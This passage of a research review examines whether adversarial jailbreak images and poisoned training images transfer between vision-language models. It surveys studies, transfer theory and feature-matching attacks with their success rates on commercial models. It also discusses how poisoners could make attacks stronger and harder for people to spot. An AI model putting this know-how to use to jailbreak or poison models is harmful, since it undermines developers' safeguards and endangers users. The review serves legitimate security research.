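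Another test used a single model at different points in its training. The surrogate was the model after one epoch (one pass through the data), and the victims were the same model after 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 epochs on the same data. The image worked less well the longer the victim had trained. After three epochs it had lost nearly all its effect, with a score of about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack. Schaeffer and colleagues mention elsewhere that success rates can vary by ten points through random sampling alone, so the remaining effect may be noise.

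The attack transferred much better when more near-copies of the victim were used as surrogates. Schaeffer and colleagues put together nine closely related models, optimised an image on eight of them and tested it on the ninth, the victim. The score came close to the maximum for every victim but one. Some victims lay between two surrogates. The two-epoch model, for example, lies between the checkpoints at 1.5 and 3 epochs. But the attack also worked on the three-epoch model, which had trained for longer than any of its surrogates.

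Attackers will rarely have eight near-copies of the victim model. They might be able to make some if the victim is a company's lightly fine-tuned version of a public VLM, since anyone can download the original and fine-tune variants of it. It is unclear how close those variants would need to be, because Schaeffer and colleagues do not precisely define "highly similar".

### One-stage and two-stage training

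The one victim model that resisted was trained in the usual two stages. The connector is first trained alone, then together with the language model. The other models skipped the first stage. The developers of Prismatic, the family of VLMs that Schaeffer and colleagues mainly used, had found that skipping it does not harm performance. This made it possible to compare a one-stage and a two-stage model that had started with identical weights in all three parts.

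An image made on the one-stage model had no effect on the two-stage model. An image optimised on all eight of its near-copies had none either.

Both models use the same frozen encoder, which turns the image into exactly the same vectors, so the attack must fail somewhere after the encoder. When the joint stage begins, the two models differ only in their connectors. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the way the encoder's output enters the language model plays a critical role in transfer.

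The evidence for this is good but incomplete. The language models also differ by the end of training, because each has adapted to a different connector, and the two-stage model has had more training. But in the other experiments, extra data and extra steps only weakened the attack, at least at first, whereas here it failed completely. The connector's starting point therefore seems the most likely cause. A cleaner test would be to train several one-stage models that differ only in their connectors' random starting weights, and check whether images transfer between them. The study doesn't include this test, and its result comes from one pair of models.

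If the connector matters this much, poisoned images might also fail to transfer. Shadowcast's images do not depend on the surrogate's connector, because feature matching never uses it. Jian and Yang's images do depend on it but still had some effect on other models, so this dependence does not rule out transfer in every setting.

### Earlier attempts

Two smaller studies had already found that adversarial images transfer badly. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, tried to make VLMs answer every question with the same sentence, an invitation to download a guide from malware.com. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, their image succeeded on 99% of new questions to LLaVA. But images made on either LLaVA or BLIP-2 never worked on the other model.

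Bailey and colleagues then optimised one image on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together. It succeeded 99.8% of the time on LLaVA, 80.6% on InstructBLIP and 0% on BLIP-2. The failure on BLIP-2 is surprising, because BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP share an encoder. The researchers had even picked the run with the lowest loss on BLIP-2.

The image did make the target sentence slightly more likely on BLIP-2, but the 0% doesn't reflect this because an answer counted only if it matched the sentence exactly. The loss on BLIP-2 fell during the search from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If that is an average per token, as is usual, the typical probability of each correct token rose from under 1% to between 2% and 5%. BLIP-2 was still far from producing the sentence.

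Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, found partial transfer with a measure that is easier to satisfy. They optimised images to make a model produce 66 derogatory sentences. They then paired each image with 1,225 text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations, and scored the models' outputs with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector. With an ordinary image, the output was toxic in 34.8% of cases for MiniGPT-4, 34.2% for InstructBLIP and 9.2% for LLaVA. Images optimised on a different model raised these rates by 8.7 to 23.3 percentage points, while images optimised on the tested model raised them by 27.1 to 43.1 percentage points.

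The largest gains from transferred images, 17.6 and 23.3 points, were between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which share an encoder and, in this study, a language model. For pairs that included LLaVA, the gains were between 8.7 and 12.3 points. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Qi and colleagues tried four perturbation limits for each pair and reported the one that worked best. Eliciting toxic language is also a weaker result than eliciting a useful answer to a dangerous question, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the study does not show that a full jailbreak transfers.

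### A model without a separate encoder

All these models pass the output of a separate vision encoder through a connector. If this design hinders transfer, images might transfer better between models without it. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) tested Chameleon, a Meta model trained on text and images together from the start. Chameleon converts each image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary and processes them like words.

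Choosing a token from a fixed list is a discrete step, so it has no gradient for an attacker to follow. Rando and colleagues trained a small network to approximate this step smoothly, and optimised their images through that network. The best images jailbroke the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon on 72.5% of 80 harmful requests not used in the optimisation. They succeeded on none with the 30-billion-parameter version. On LLaVA-1.6, which has the usual separate encoder, the rate was 10.0%, compared with 8.8% without an attack, a difference of one request.

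The failure on the larger Chameleon is less informative than it looks, because the 72.5% comes from running the model with the approximating network in place. When Rando and colleagues removed the network, images of this type, each optimised for a single request, scored 0% even on the model they were made for. A second type of image, optimised through a different approximation, still scored 47.5%, which makes it a fairer test of transfer. These images also scored 0% on the larger model.

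The larger Chameleon is also very hard to attack. It refused 98.8% of the requests without any attack, and Rando and colleagues note that Chameleon models often refuse harmless requests too. They also tested GCG, which searches for a string of nonsense text to add to a request. GCG strings had a success rate of at most 6.3% on this model, but one reached 41.3% on LLaVA-1.6, so text attacks can transfer to a model on which the images failed.

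### Whether an image has too many free pixels

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image may simply offer too many ways to succeed. A GCG string of 20 tokens, with up to 160,000 choices for each, has at most about 10^104 possible values. A 512-pixel image with three colour channels and 256 levels per channel has:

256^(512 × 512 × 3) ≈ 10^1,900,000

Qi and colleagues had made a similar comparison for MiniGPT-4 a year earlier, with about 10^362,507 possible images against 10^128 possible texts, to explain why images are easier to attack with. Schaeffer and colleagues use the comparison to explain why the attacks do not transfer. If a vast number of images jailbreak the surrogate and only a tiny share of them also work on the victim, the search will almost certainly stop at an image that fails on the victim.

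The experiments with groups of eight models fit this idea well. If suitable images were scarce, finding one that works on eight models should be harder than finding one for a single model, but the search took no longer and ended with the same loss. Adding more surrogates may therefore never narrow the choice of images enough to produce one that transfers.

The number of possible images cannot be the whole explanation, though. Image classifiers also take inputs with hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and adversarial images often transfer between them. In the test with eight near-copies, the image had exactly as many free pixels as in the test with eight unrelated models, yet it transferred almost perfectly. What changed was how much the surrogates resembled the victim. (One proposed account of this resemblance compares how different models arrange their internal representations.)

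Even within a perturbation budget of 8/255, each colour value has up to 17 options, which leaves about 10^970,000 versions of a 512-by-512-pixel image. Poisoned images can be chosen from a similarly large set, and they have partly transferred between models.

Having fewer options does not make transfer reliable either. Rando and colleagues optimised GCG strings on 1, 10 and 20 requests, and these succeeded on LLaVA-1.6 in 21.3%, 41.3% and 7.5% of cases, respectively. Each additional request should narrow the choice of strings, but the string optimised on 20 requests did worse than no attack at all. Chameleon represents an image as 1,024 tokens with 16,384 options each, so an image can reach the model in at most about 10^4,300 ways, far fewer than the number of possible pixel images. Transfer was no better, although this is a weak test because the victim model refuses nearly everything.

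The idea is more plausible as a claim about the objective than about the number of pixels. Any pattern that makes the surrogate comply lowers the loss, even if it relies on details no other model has. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore suggest that better constraints or a different optimisation method might produce images that transfer. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and say that their findings "might have been significantly different" with another method. They also stress that they "do not claim that transfer attacks against VLMs do not exist". Bailey and colleagues had already mentioned transferable attacks that altered an image's features to change what it appears to show.

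### Reports of successful transfer

Some papers report jailbreak images that transfer, but their success rates mean little without the rate for an ordinary image on the same model. Niu and colleagues (2024), for example, counted any answer as a success unless it opened with a stock refusal, and they gave no rates for unattacked models. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent the prompt from one of the published examples to the same model, LLaVA, without an image, they got nearly the same answer.

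More recently, *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (Guan, Jin and Wang, 2026) claimed transfer between the same three models that Qi and colleagues used, with the same toxicity test but a different way of optimising the images. Images made on InstructBLIP led to toxic output in up to 61.6% of cases for LLaVA and 46.7% for MiniGPT-4. These rates are 52.4 points above the paper's unattacked rate for LLaVA but only 11.9 points above it for MiniGPT-4. The paper's headline figure for transfer, 64.2%, is for images made on MiniGPT-4 and shown to InstructBLIP, which already produced toxic text in 34.2% of cases without an attack.

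The table shows how often each victim's output was toxic, depending on which model the image came from.

| Victim | Limit on pixel changes | No attack | Image from MiniGPT-4 | Image from InstructBLIP | Image from LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 16/255 | 34.8% | 47.4% | 46.6% | 47.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | none | 34.8% | 54.1% | 38.2% | 35.8% |
| InstructBLIP | 16/255 | 34.2% | 56.6% | 55.5% | 56.8% |
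| InstructBLIP | none | 34.2% | 64.2% | 64.0% | 63.1% |
| LLaVA | 16/255 | 9.2% | 60.3% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| LLaVA | none | 9.2% | 61.3% | 59.8% | 60.1% |

In five of the six rows, the source of the image makes almost no difference. LLaVA's output was toxic about 60% of the time with images made on another model, and no more often with images made on LLaVA itself. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, LLaVA's rate was 52.3% with its own images and about 20% with transferred ones.

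Guan and colleagues' images may exploit a weakness all three models share. But the rates would look the same if the optimised pattern mattered little and the models produced more toxic text because the setup differed from the one used to measure the unattacked rates. The unattacked rates are identical to those Qi and colleagues published, and for MiniGPT-4 the standard deviations also match, so Guan and colleagues probably took them from the earlier paper instead of measuring them again. A difference in prompts or settings between the two studies could then account for some or even most of the gain on LLaVA.

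To find out, they would need to run the same models in the same setup with ordinary images and with images containing random noise.

The exception in the table is MiniGPT-4 with no limit on the pixel changes. The image optimised on MiniGPT-4 itself raised the rate by 19.3 points, so the optimisation clearly had an effect. The image from InstructBLIP raised it by 3.4 points and the image from LLaVA by 1.0, which is within the measurement error.

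## The case that transfer depends on how far models' internal representations agree

Adversarial images often transfer between image classifiers, and text jailbreaks often transfer between language models, but image jailbreaks almost never transfer between VLMs. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* (ICLR 2026) offers one explanation for all three facts. It divides attacks into two kinds. An input-space attack changes something every model can receive, such as pixels or text, and tends to transfer. A representation-space attack changes the vectors a model computes internally, and transfers only if the target model arranges its vectors in much the same way. The researchers classify image attacks on VLMs as representation-space attacks.

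The details below come from an earlier version of the paper, dated October 2025. Its experiments do not include poisoned training data, so its implications for poisoning must be inferred.

### Two networks that compute the same function

The argument starts from a very simple network:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Here φ turns the input x into a vector of H numbers, and the readout w combines them into a single score, for instance how strongly the model leans towards a harmful answer. Now take a second network with the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the readout Qᵀw, where Q is a rotation (possibly with a reflection). Its output is:

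(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x)

The two networks give the same score for every input, including inputs an attacker has altered, so an input-space attack transfers between them perfectly.

Suppose the attacker instead adds a vector δ to the internal representation. The first network's score changes by w · δ, and the second network's by (Qᵀw) · δ, which equals w · Qδ. For a given length of δ, the strongest attack on the first network points along w. The share of its effect that survives in the second network is the transfer ratio:

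R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖²

R is the cosine of the angle between w and the rotated w. The attack keeps its full strength when R is 1, has no effect when R is 0, and pushes the score in the wrong direction when R is negative.

If Q is a random rotation, Qw points in a random direction, and in a space with many dimensions two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. R then averages zero, and its expected size, ignoring the sign, is about √(2/(πH)). Many language models with seven or eight billion parameters use vectors of 4,096 numbers, which gives:

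√(2 / (π × 4096)) ≈ 0.012

An internal change copied from one such network to the other would keep a little over 1% of its effect on average, and half the time that remaining effect would work against the attacker. To compensate, the attacker would need a change about 80 times as large, and it would still have to have the right sign by chance. The paper also bounds the chance of an unusually favourable rotation. With 4,096 dimensions, the probability that even a tenth of the effect survives is below three in a billion.

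### Classifiers and soft prompts

The researchers tested this on ten ResNet18 networks, a standard type of image classifier, trained on the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. They optimised a single pattern of pixel changes to fool one network on many images, and it fooled the other nine about as often or slightly less often. They then optimised a change to the activations of a hidden layer. This change worked as well as the pixel pattern on the original network but failed on the other nine, whichever layer they chose.

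That failure is unsurprising, because nothing makes corresponding units learn the same function in networks that start from different random weights. A change copied unit by unit should therefore not have the same effect in the second network. The experiment shows that the derivation also holds for trained, nonlinear networks, but most other theories of transfer would predict the same result.

For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors placed before a request's word embeddings and need not correspond to real words. They optimised each soft prompt, 80 vectors long, to make one model comply with harmful requests. Soft prompts can only be transferred between models that use vectors of the same length, so the researchers sorted eight models into three groups by vector length. The optimisation was unstable, but the soft prompts that jailbroke the model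 they were optimised on nearly always failed on the others in its group.

Soft prompts did transfer between versions of one model. The researchers fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model separately on three datasets and saved it every 200 steps up to step 800, which gave 13 versions including the original. Many of the soft prompts worked as well on the other versions as on the one they were made for.

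### Two measures of alignment

To check whether alignment explains this difference, the researchers ran 100 text passages through each model and compared the vectors from the same layer. They first measured cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two models' vectors for the same passage, averaged over the passages. It was above 0.9 between the fine-tuned versions of Llama and below 0.05 between unrelated models.

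Their second measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced as a way to compare networks. If X and Y hold the two models' vectors, one row per input, with each column's average subtracted, then:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA works out how similar each model finds every pair of inputs, and then how well the two models agree about those similarities. The fine-tuned versions scored above 0.99, while unrelated pairs ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99.

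Of these two measures, only cosine similarity fits the theory. Rotating all of a model's vectors doesn't change the similarities between inputs, so it doesn't change CKA either. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this property because the choice of coordinates inside a network is largely arbitrary. But as a result, the two networks in the derivation have a CKA of exactly 1 even though representation-space attacks fail to transfer between them.

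The high CKA scores are also unreliable because of a bias in the measure. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show that standard CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random data when each vector has far more entries than there are inputs. An approximate formula they quote gives a score of about 0.976 for 100 inputs and vectors of 4,096 random numbers. Real activations are less evenly spread than random numbers, so they can score lower, but a score of 0.99 is still weak evidence that two models are alike. The formula printed in the transfer paper also omits the subtraction of averages, and this omission can inflate the score further.

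### Text and images in vision-language models

The researchers next tested 16 Prismatic VLMs, from the same family that Schaeffer and colleagues had used for their image jailbreaks. They optimised GCG text suffixes on two VLMs at a time, using up to 25 harmful requests, and tested each suffix on the other 14. Every suffix transferred, though how well depended on the model being attacked. The jailbreak images had failed to transfer even when optimised on eight VLMs.

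However, the VLMs received no image in this test. Their encoders and connectors were not used, so the result concerns transfer between the language models inside them. Some victims probably contained the same language model as a surrogate, with slightly different fine-tuning. Still, the test shows that these language models are not unusually hard to jailbreak, so the images must have failed for another reason.

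To look for this agreement, the researchers gave the VLMs 100 CIFAR-10 photographs and compared their vectors after the encoder, after the connector and in the last layer of the language model. No pair of VLMs had similar vectors by cosine similarity after the connector, but VLMs with the same language model had very similar ones in the last layer. The connectors evidently produce quite different vectors for the same photograph, which a shared language model then makes similar. This fits the earlier finding that a jailbreak image failed on a VLM with the same encoder but a differently trained connector.

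In the last experiment, the researchers took an image's vectors after the connector and optimised changes to them against the language model alone. They inserted the altered vectors into other VLMs at the same point, and these attacks did transfer. They conclude that the connector is what stops ordinary jailbreak images from transferring.

The result supports that conclusion, but it would not help an attacker much, because nobody can upload vectors to a VLM. The attacker would need a picture that the victim's own connector turns into the same vectors. The attack also closely resembles a soft prompt, and soft prompts failed to transfer between unrelated language models, so it presumably works only where the language models are closely related.

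### Whether an image is an input or an internal change

A photograph is a shared input in the same sense as a sentence, because every VLM receives the same pixels. If two VLMs differed in the way the derivation assumes, with one connector rotating its output and the language model after it undoing the rotation, any image would have the same effect on both. Taken literally, the derivation implies that adversarial images transfer between VLMs, so the researchers need a further argument to conclude that they don't.

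*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* argues that VLMs share a tokenizer, which splits text into items from a fixed list, but that each VLM maps images through its own continuous connector. The same pixel change therefore produces nearly perpendicular vectors in different VLMs.

This argument is most convincing for two VLMs that have the same language model but different connectors. The representation changes while the readout stays roughly fixed, so the readout does not compensate for the rotation. But a random rotation would also make the second VLM misread ordinary photographs, which it reads well. The two connectors must therefore agree on the directions that matter for ordinary images and disagree on others, and the jailbreak image must depend on those where they disagree. This is a plausible explanation of the failures, but the researchers proved a different claim.

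Continuous, model-specific processing cannot be the whole reason either. Image classifiers also process pixels through their own layers, yet pixel attacks transferred between the ten ResNet18 networks even though their hidden layers were unaligned. Text processing is model-specific too, since Llama and Gemma have different tokenizers and embedding tables.

The Chameleon models tested by Rando and colleagues are another difficult case, though they are weak evidence because the larger model refuses nearly everything. The two sizes apparently share one fixed list of image tokens, so images should transfer between them as text does, but they did not. The researchers suggest that the two sizes represent images too differently, though they did not measure this.

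The earlier version of the paper also discusses studies where images did transfer between VLMs. It notes that these mostly had easier goals, such as toxic output in general or a particular wrong answer, and suggests that aiming for a universal jailbreak may make an image attack more like a representation-space attack. If so, whether an attack counts as representation-space depends on the attacker's goal and is a matter of degree. The term could then become just a name for attacks that fail to transfer.

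*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) offers an older account that avoids this problem. It links transfer to whether the surrogate's and the victim's gradients point the same way, and to how large the victim's input gradients are. For adversarial images, these gradients show how each pixel affects the loss. Every model takes the same pixels as input, so the gradients can be compared directly even if one model's internal representations are rotated relative to the other's. The study also covers poisoning attacks, but these aimed to lower accuracy in general rather than to teach one chosen mistake. Measuring gradient alignment on the Prismatic VLMs would be a fairer test of why images fail to transfer than comparing their vectors after the connector.

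Text attacks also seem to depend on how models represent their inputs. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 language models and found that text jailbreaks never transferred weakly between the most similar pairs. They measured similarity by whether two models place the same harmless prompts close together, so rotating a model's representations does not change the result. A later version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that persona-based jailbreaks transfer far more often than cipher-based ones. Both are input-space attacks, so dividing attacks into input-space attacks and others leaves much of the variation in transfer unexplained.

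### How far real encoders differ by a rotation

The researchers acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation. For some vision encoders, though, a rotation accounts for much of the difference. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, compared independently trained pairs: two CLIP models trained on different data, CLIP with SigLIP, and CLIP with FLAVA, another model trained on images and text. For photographs of pets, the cosine similarity between the two models' vectors started near zero. It rose to between about 0.8 and 0.9 after they applied the single rotation that best aligned the two sets of vectors. Photographs from 10 to 15 breeds were enough to find a rotation that worked on the rest.

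Two models can therefore agree extensively even when the cosine similarity between their vectors is near zero, and this agreement is what matters to an attacker who alters pixels. The rotation still leaves some disagreement. At a cosine of 0.9, the unmatched part of the vector is 44% as long as the whole vector, and at 0.8 it is 60% as long. The true mismatch is probably larger, because Gupta and colleagues subtracted each model's average vector before rotating and then added the second model's average back, which raises the similarity of every pair.

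They also used ordinary photographs and each encoder's final summary vector, not the patch vectors that most VLMs use. Zhang and colleagues found that, at the patch level, different encoders assign high importance to different regions of the same picture. If the encoders differed only by a rotation, they would respond to the same regions.

Models' representations are most likely to disagree on altered images. *Shadowcast* depends on finding two images that look entirely different but have nearly the same representation. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports that such pairs are easy to find for standard networks. A match found in one network may not hold in another.

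Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich came close to testing this idea directly on image classifiers in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025). They changed a photograph until its vector in one classifier nearly matched that of a photograph from another class. With standard classifiers, the changed image still looked like the original, much as a *Shadowcast* poison does. They then ran other classifiers on these images and checked whether the predictions agreed.

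Agreement rose with adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small changes to its input. To match a target's vector in such a network, an image has to take on visible parts of the target, such as a fish's fins, and other networks recognise those too. But on ordinary photographs, the classifiers' predictions agreed less as robustness increased. Similarity on ordinary images is therefore a poor guide to how two networks will treat altered ones. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) makes the related point that standard CKA tends to miss differences in how networks respond to small changes in an image.

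The encoders in most VLMs have had no adversarial training, so feature-matching poisons should lose much of their effect when the encoder changes. The size of this loss is uncertain because Klabunde and colleagues studied classifiers and set no limit like 8/255 on the pixel changes.

### What the theory implies for poisoned images

The following predictions are an inference from the derivation. Suppose the encoder is frozen and a single readout w stands in for everything after it. A poisoned image p has the features φ(p). One step of ordinary gradient descent on p changes the readout from w to w + cφ(p), where c depends on the step size and on how far the current answer is from the caption. The score for an unaltered photograph o of the original concept then changes by:

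c φ(p) · φ(o)

In the rotated network, the two feature vectors are Q⁻¹φ(p) and Q⁻¹φ(o). Their dot product is the same, so training on the poisoned image has the same effect. The readout is trained in the victim's own coordinates, so the attacker doesn't need to know them. By contrast, a random rotation destroys almost the entire effect of a representation-space attack.

What matters is how far the alteration moves the output of the victim's encoder, G. Suppose it moves the features a fraction t of the way from G(d) to G(o), where d is the unaltered photograph of the destination concept. Compared with training on d itself, the extra effect on the score is:

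c t [‖G(o)‖² − G(d) · G(o)]

If c is about the same in both cases, the extra effect is proportional to t, so an alteration that moves the features a third of the way has a third of the full effect at each step. On this reasoning, poisoned images should usually transfer only partially, and transfer should depend on a kind of agreement that the cosine similarity of raw vectors does not measure.

The connector should also matter less than it does for jailbreak images, because the victim's connector trains on the poisoned image. Jian and Yang's poisons were fitted to the whole surrogate, yet they partly worked on other VLMs. They should have failed if all adversarial changes to images were representation-space attacks. The victims' language models also differ in size from the surrogate's and use vectors of a different length, so they could not share the coordinate-by-coordinate alignment that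 allowed soft prompts to transfer.

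## Whether matching encoder features transfers better than steering the output

A poisoned image in Shadowcast only has to produce the same features as another photograph, while the jailbreak images that failed to transfer had to make a whole VLM write particular text. If matching features transfers between models and steering the output does not, the poisoning and jailbreak studies conflict much less than they seem to.

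Most of the evidence on this question comes from adversarial images shown to trained models. Feature matching now changes how most leading commercial models describe an image, at least when the attacker is allowed to alter the pixels more than a poisoner usually does. But these studies count success differently from the jailbreak studies, and hardly any of them compare feature matching with output steering under the same conditions.

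### What each goal requires

In feature matching, the attacker picks a target image t and alters another image x to maximise:

cos( F(x), F(t) )

where F is the surrogate's encoder. This is nearly the same as Shadowcast's objective, which used the distance between the features instead of the angle.

There is good reason to expect images made by matching encoder features to transfer. If the alteration moves the victim's features, as well as the surrogate's, towards those of an ordinary photograph, the rest of the victim model will turn them into a description, because it learned to describe features like these in training. Output steering lacks this advantage because the search can stop at any pattern that makes the surrogate produce the target text, even if the pattern's features are unlike those of any ordinary picture. The victim's training does not link such features to that text.

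### Early tests on open models

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, tested two kinds of feature matching with an attack called AttackVLM. They paired each of a set of ordinary photographs with an unrelated caption that they wanted the victim model to produce. One version matched the photograph's features to those of the caption, which is possible because encoders such as CLIP place images and text in the same space. The other used an image generator to create a picture from the caption, then matched the photograph's features to those of the picture.

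They used CLIP and BLIP (an earlier model from the makers of BLIP-2) as surrogates, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They then asked each victim what the image contained and compared its answer with the chosen caption. The scores below are cosine similarities between the text vectors of the two, averaged over several CLIP text encoders, not success rates. UniDiffuser generates both images and text, and Img2Prompt turns an image into a text prompt for a language model.

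| Victim | Unaltered image | Matched to caption | Matched to drawing | Matched to drawing, then refined with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.483 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.483 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

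Matching the drawing worked better than matching the caption on all six models, but neither had much effect on LLaVA or Img2Prompt. LLaVA's score rose by only 0.012, so feature matching does not reliably transfer. The caption-matching scores for BLIP and BLIP-2 are identical for every text encoder, so one of those rows is probably a copying error.

In the last column's test, the attacker repeatedly queried the victim and used its answers to improve the image, so the results are not evidence of transfer. Nearly all of the gain on LLaVA came from these queries.

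On the surrogates themselves, the order was reversed. With one of the CLIP encoders, caption matching raised the similarity between image and caption from 0.142 to 0.570, while drawing matching raised it to only 0.302. The drawing, which shows the caption's subject, scored 0.313. The caption-matched image probably scored so much higher than the drawing because it exploits a quirk of that encoder. Zhao, Pang and colleagues also suspect overfitting.

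AttackVLM suggests that matching the features of another image transfers better than matching those of a sentence. Both versions use only encoders, so the comparison does not show that feature matching transfers better than output steering.

### M-Attack

M-Attack, introduced by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, got much better results on commercial models. It also matches a target image, but it compares the target with randomly chosen parts of the altered image instead of always using the whole, and it does so on three CLIP encoders at once. It could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, twice the limit in Shadowcast and AttackVLM.

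On 100 pairs of images, M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and 94% on its reasoning model o1. It succeeded 78% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AttackVLM succeeded at most 2% of the time on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Li and colleagues also found that, of the versions they tried, the one whose features came closest to the target's on the surrogate models had the lowest success rate when transferred. That version compared whole images with whole images. Using a single surrogate instead of three also cut success by about 40%.

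Shadowcast poisons images by matching the whole image on a single encoder, and both of those choices did badly here. Its randomly cropped images from InstructBLIP are a partial exception. They transferred more consistently than the uncropped ones from MiniGPT-v2, though the evidence for this comes from a single task. Shadowcast may therefore weaken on new models partly because of its search method, and a poisoner who borrowed from M-Attack might lose less strength.

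### Newer models and smaller changes

M-Attack works less well on OpenAI's newer models and much better on Anthropic's. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that it succeeds 40% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 85% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5. They noticed that its search direction changes almost completely from one step to the next, because a small shift in the chosen part of the image greatly changes the gradient. Their version, M-Attack-V2, averages over several parts at each step and uses four CLIP encoders. With the same budget of 16/255, it succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 97% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

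These rates are imprecise because the main comparison used only 100 pairs of images, which gives a rate of 60% a margin of error of about ten points. In another of the paper's experiments, M-Attack-V2 scored 68% on GPT-6 Astra with the same budget, and on 1,000 pairs it scored 53%. On GPT-6 Luna, a sister model, it scored 76% in the main comparison, 58% in the other experiment and 61% on 1,000 pairs. M-Attack-V2 is clearly better than M-Attack, but a ten-point gap between two victim models may be due to chance.

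The budget has a large effect. The table shows how often M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 succeeded with different limits on the change to each pixel.

| Victim | Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | M-Attack | 26% | 82% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | M-Attack | 11% | 46% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | M-Attack | 1% | 5% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | M-Attack-V2 | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | M-Attack-V2 | 20% | 51% | 64% |
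| Gemini 3.8 Flash | M-Attack-V2 | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| Grok 4.7 | M-Attack-V2 | 57% | 98% | 100% |

The middle column is the relevant one for poisoning because Shadowcast and the attack by Jian and Yang both keep perturbations within 8/255. At that limit, feature matching works on about half the images for the two GPT-6 models, so it does not depend entirely on the larger limit.

A poisoner has a reason to keep to the smaller budget, since people notice fewer of the altered images. Zhao, Li and colleagues showed people a mixture of clean and altered images and asked them to pick out the altered ones. Participants spotted 42% of the altered images at 16/255 and 27% at 8/255, and wrongly flagged 2% and 7% of the clean ones, respectively. Someone checking training data without expecting an attack would presumably notice fewer.

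### What counts as success

In both M-Attack papers, the victim model describes the altered image and the target image, and a language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating above 0.3 counts as a success, so the victim doesn't have to produce any particular words, and a rather loose resemblance is enough.

A second measure shows how loose the similarity rating is. Li and colleagues labelled each target image with a few keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o's descriptions matched at least one keyword for 82% of the altered images, more than half of the keywords for 54%, and all of them for 13%. The attack succeeded on 95% by the similarity rating, so at least 13 of the 100 images counted as successes even though their descriptions matched no keywords.

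Some of the keyword matches are also luck. AttackVLM's images almost never succeeded on GPT-4o, yet 7% to 9% of the descriptions still matched a keyword. Luck cannot explain M-Attack's much higher rate of 82%, but the 95% is not the share of images that GPT-4o fully mistakes for the target.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, raised the threshold to 0.5 and tested 24 models with a perturbation budget of 16/255. On ten leading commercial models, the average success rate was 36.2% for M-Attack, 65.5% for M-Attack-V2 and 77.1% for their own method, O-Attack. M-Attack's rate fell from above 90% because of some mixture of the stricter threshold and newer models, and separating the two effects would require testing the same answers at both thresholds.

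O-Attack also complicates AttackVLM's finding about captions. It matches both a target image and its captions, using several later layers of three CLIP encoders. When Nie and colleagues removed the captions, the average on six commercial models dropped from 81.4% to 64.2%. Captions may therefore help when combined with a target image, even if they are a poor target alone.

Attacks without a target have an easier task. Zhang and colleagues only try to spoil the description, and report a success rate of 81.7% on GPT-5.4. When Nie and colleagues tested two targeted attacks on the same model, M-Attack-V2 succeeded 32% of the time and O-Attack 52%. All three attacks used a nominal budget of 8/255 and several CLIP surrogates. The judges and images differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the need to hit a particular target.

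Concept poisoning needs a target, because moving the features at random would not teach the victim model anything about the original concept. The targeted results are therefore the better guide, although they may not match the label poisons perfectly. The targets in these studies are mostly whole scenes, while the label poisons have to turn one man's face into another's or swap two dashboard lights. These changes could be easier, because the images start out more alike, or harder, because the model must pick up a fine detail.

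### How this differs from forbidden text

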